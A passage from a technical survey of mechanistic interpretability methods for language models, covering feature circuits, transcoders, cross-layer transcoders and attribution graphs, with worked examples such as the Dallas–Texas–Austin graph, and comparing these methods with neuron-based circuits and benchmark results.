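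The search was similar to edge attribution patching (EAP). It used corrupted prompts, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold, then scored the edges and applied a second threshold to them.

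On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. The counts are not directly comparable, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance. The tests also left the first two layers intact, since features there often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

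A circuit small enough to read can leave out much of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained and labelled them by hand. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the inserted clause and carry the subject's number past it. The account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

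Features proved more useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then examined the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which required no examples that separated gender from profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

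### Transcoders: connections that don't depend on the input

Autoencoder features describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. Each feature may involve many neurons, and each neuron's response to a feature depends on the rest of its input. Patching can show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

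Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP block with a wider network that imitates it. This transcoder takes the block's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a feature. Its row of W_enc, the encoder vector, determines when the feature activates, and its column of W_dec, the decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the output. The training loss is

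‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder predicts the output of the block from the input to the block. Its features therefore stand in for the block's non-linear computation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder · the later feature's encoder)

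Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (1, 0.5) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.4, 0.2), so their dot product is 0.5. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2 on one prompt and 6 on another, it contributes 1 to the later feature's input on the first prompt and 3 on the second. The dot product is the same on every prompt because it depends only on the transcoders' weights.

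Applying the same calculation to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". To test how much such information reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features did without seeing the text that activated them. They traced one feature back to others for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. From these they guessed that it responded to semicolons between academic citations, and the text confirmed the guess.

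They also tested transcoders on the Greater-Than task, which had been used to test ACDC. In the MLP block that matters most, keeping a few transcoder features recovered more of the model's performance than keeping the same number of neurons. This advantage disappeared at the 24th feature, which raised all years equally and made the answers worse. Even the complete transcoder did not restore full performance. In a blind comparison on another model, people could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so the extra information transcoders give about computation did not appear to make their features harder to interpret.

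### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic built on this work to trace how a language model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. A feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer, but can add to the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the block in layer l is

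ŷ_l = W_(1→l) a_1 + W_(2→l) a_2 + … + W_(l→l) a_l

Here a_k holds the activations of the features in layer k, and W_(k→l) converts them into contributions to layer l. Many models strengthen the same signal layer after layer, so ordinary transcoders often need a chain of nearly identical features. For an analogy about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced this to features in the first layer. For another analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

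Replacing every MLP block with its transcoder prediction gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version, the local replacement model, to study a particular prompt:

1. Run the original model and store its attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Add a constant to each predicted MLP output to make up its difference from the real one. These constants become error nodes.
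3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their stored values.
4. Starting from the output and the active features, use backpropagation to calculate how much each earlier node contributes to them.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, then label and group the rest.

The corrections in the second step guarantee that the local replacement model's output is identical to the original model's on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

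Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the activation functions of the features. The input to a feature, before its activation function, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge weight = (activation of s) × (change in t's input per unit of s)

This remains a gradient calculation, but no longer an approximation of one within the local replacement model, because the paths it measures are linear.

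### A graph with three features

When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to finish the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". Suppose a much simplified graph has one feature for "Dallas", one for "Texas" and one that promotes the word "Austin". The numbers here are invented:

| Edge | Source activation | Change per unit | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt → Dallas | – | – | 4.0 |
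| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error → Texas | – | – | 1.0 |
| Dallas → say "Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Texas → say "Austin" | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Say "Austin" → output | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The incoming edges of the Texas feature add up to 3, which is its activation. The "Austin" feature gets 1 directly from Dallas and 3 through Texas, so its activation is 4.

To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the total entering the same node. Texas then gets 2/3 of its input from Dallas and 1/3 from the error, while the "Austin" feature gets 1/4 from Dallas and 3/4 from Texas. Multiplying these shares along each path and adding up the paths gives each node's influence on the output, which is 0.75 for Texas, 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75 for Dallas, and 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 for the error. Dallas has as much influence as Texas despite its weak direct edge because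 it also acts through Texas.

If A is the table of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes.

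The influence calculation also gives a replacement score, the share of influence that starts in the words of the prompt rather than error nodes. The score is 0.75 in the example. For one prompt to a small 18-layer model, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer, with 10 million features in both cases.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The published graph for the same prompt contains many more features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) grouped those with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. One path leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another joins it from "capital" through "say a capital". "Dallas" also links directly to "say Austin". The graph suggests that the model works out the answer in two steps and also uses a memorised shortcut.

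To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features for California, and inserted them into the Dallas run while suppressing those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression tests, because a general disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state.

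Interventions don't always have the expected effect. To add 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a path that estimates the size of the answer with one that finds its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92 (from 6 + 6), but the model answered 91.

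These interventions are also less controlled than the earlier swaps between matched prompts. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough, so the researchers usually pushed them to negative multiples of their normal values, which the transcoder never produces. They tried different ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest effect. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, since adding a feature's output will change a later feature that reads it directly. The informative results are changes further downstream, especially in the model's answer.

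### How closely the substitute matches the model

Without error corrections, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The figure would be higher on an easier test set, because Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the study's own prompts, and concludes that poor transcoders do not explain why it found no circuit for one behaviour. Matching outputs are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a replacement model can produce the same token through different internal computations.

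Interventions are a better check. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more with each following layer. Larger transcoders reproduced activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so scale alone may not bring the two models' mechanisms closer together.

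Lindsey and colleagues also judged the graphs by whether they learned something from them, which they did for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### What changed from edge attribution patching

The edge weights in an attribution graph are closely related to EAP scores, which multiply a change in activation by a gradient. In an attribution graph, the change is from the feature's activation to zero, as in the 2019 head score, and the gradient is of the next feature's input instead of the final metric. Ameisen and colleagues place ACDC and attribution patching among the earlier automatic methods and credit the core of their graph construction to Dunefsky and colleagues. Ranking, pruning and testing by intervention carry over from the search for circuits of heads.

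The largest change is that the graph describes a substitute for the model. EAP's estimate of an edge may be wrong, but the edge connects real heads and blocks, whereas an attribution graph can be wrong about the original model even if every edge is measured exactly. Building the substitute also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. The trained transcoder can then be used on any prompt.

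A graph also covers one prompt instead of an average over a dataset. This avoids merging different mechanisms into one circuit, as can happen with EAP-IG, and requires no corrupted prompt, but it makes it harder to generalize across prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so finding what the prompts have in common depends on how a person groups the features.

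Corrupted prompts remain useful when a behavior depends on features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan shows only active features, so it leaves out the suppressed ones, whose inactivity lets the model answer. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

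### Errors and missing attention

Error nodes are the most visible gap in these graphs. They feed into other nodes, but the graph doesn't explain where they come from. When a user hid a request for malware in text with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse. Better transcoders would reduce this problem, and error nodes at least show where an explanation stops. EAP has no error nodes because its nodes are the model's own parts.

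Frozen attention patterns leave a less visible gap, because the graph does not show why a head attended to a particular token. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that information travels from the earlier "Sally" to the output. In multiple-choice questions, it traces the letter B from the chosen option but does not show how the model recognised that option as correct. Path patching had already found such links through queries and keys in 2022, so the newer method was a step back in this respect.

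*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this four months later by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding the results to attribution graphs. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Since each is a sum of contributions from features, the score can be split into contributions from pairs of features, such as "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also perform a function together, in which case the pairs in any one head explain only part of it.

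### Substitutes with a different mechanism

Cross-layer features simplify a graph by skipping steps that the original model may take. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't contain this interaction. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model does work that way.

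Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to substitutes more generally. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the block it imitates, so an explanation in terms of its features is hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. It may also fail on inputs unlike those used to train it. They instead split the model's own weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors:

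W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + …

Training aims to find pieces such that only a few matter on any given input. The output must stay the same when the others are partly or wholly removed, even when an adversary chooses the most damaging combination. A similar test had been proposed for pruned circuits in sparse models, where the effects of missing parts can cancel out by chance.

Bushnaq and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using fewer active pieces than transcoders needed at the same accuracy, under standard training. They also traced graphs through the pieces and edited some of them by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. One example is attention to the previous token, a function that researchers had assigned to particular heads in GPT-2 small. The evidence so far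 comes from one small model, but if larger models are similar, this computation should not be divided by head.

### The benchmark result on autoencoder features

If features are the right units, they should make it easier to find where a model stores a particular piece of information. MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, tests this with interchange interventions. A person specifies a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A method then selects features that might hold it, and the benchmark replaces their values with those from a second prompt. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer implied by the variable's new value.

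These are averages over layers:

| Variable | Model | Raw coordinates | Autoencoder features | Directions learned for the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer | Llama-3.1 | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| Carried digit in addition | Llama-3.1 | 47 | 38 | 54 |

The last column comes from distributed alignment search, which has an advantage because it trains directions to fit the chosen variable. The other two columns are more comparable, because both use a learned mask to select from units that nobody designed for the task. Autoencoder features generally did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector, though in a few cases they did slightly better in the best layer.

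Marks and colleagues had already argued that methods that need a variable in advance can't find mechanisms nobody has thought of, which was the reason for using features. The benchmark doesn't measure that benefit, because it tests whether methods can find variables that are already known. But it does undermine the assumption that autoencoders divide activations into the same units the model uses. The result applies only indirectly to attribution graphs, because the benchmark tested autoencoders and not transcoders.

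### Back to neurons

The 2024 comparison in which neurons looked so inefficient used an unfavourable definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted each coordinate of a block's output as one. An MLP block first computes a longer list of activations, one per neuron, and then mixes them into that output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used the activations before the mixing, which made the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP) closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed the behaviour almost completely.

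The study also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found small sets of neurons involved in steps such as mapping a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Tracing neurons requires no replacement model and leaves no reconstruction error, although RelP still holds attention patterns fixed when computing attributions.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made a worse replacement model than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. But after they trained one linear correction to each block's output, the neuron-based model matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoder-based one did. Transcoders still reproduced the blocks' outputs more accurately, so part of what transcoders learn seems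 to have little effect on predictions.

Many transcoder features turned out to be close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. Such features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, but were much rarer in early layers. These neuron-like features also matched how the original block responds to small changes in its input, while the other features mostly did not.

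Transcoders were trained more than once to see which features recurred. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 had a close match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Larger dictionaries therefore find more stable features that don't correspond to single neurons.

Transcoders are still better at capturing very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects it. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range. Neurons seem like a sensible starting point for a model's late layers and need much less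 compute, but transcoders are still better for early layers and rare phrases.

Others have tried to make the model itself easier to take apart, as Gao and colleagues did by training transformers with few nonzero weights.

### Open tools and later uses

Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Hanna had earlier introduced EAP-IG, and Piotrowski later co-wrote the comparison with neurons. For a model with trained transcoders, the library computes the graph for a prompt, displays it in a browser, and lets the user test the graph by changing features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts graphs and a joint set of replications by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software to train cross-layer transcoders for models that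 lack suitable transcoders.

Labelling and grouping still take the most human effort. Ameisen and colleagues tried to cluster features automatically, but no method they tried handled all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both steps for graphs of neurons. It groups neurons by their attribution patterns and uses a language model to describe each group.

Researchers have also applied the method to new questions and kinds of model. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the previous line, and suppressing them changed the final word. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder graphs to study planning in other models, limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential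 features to save memory. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Each graph explains one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one position and step, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.
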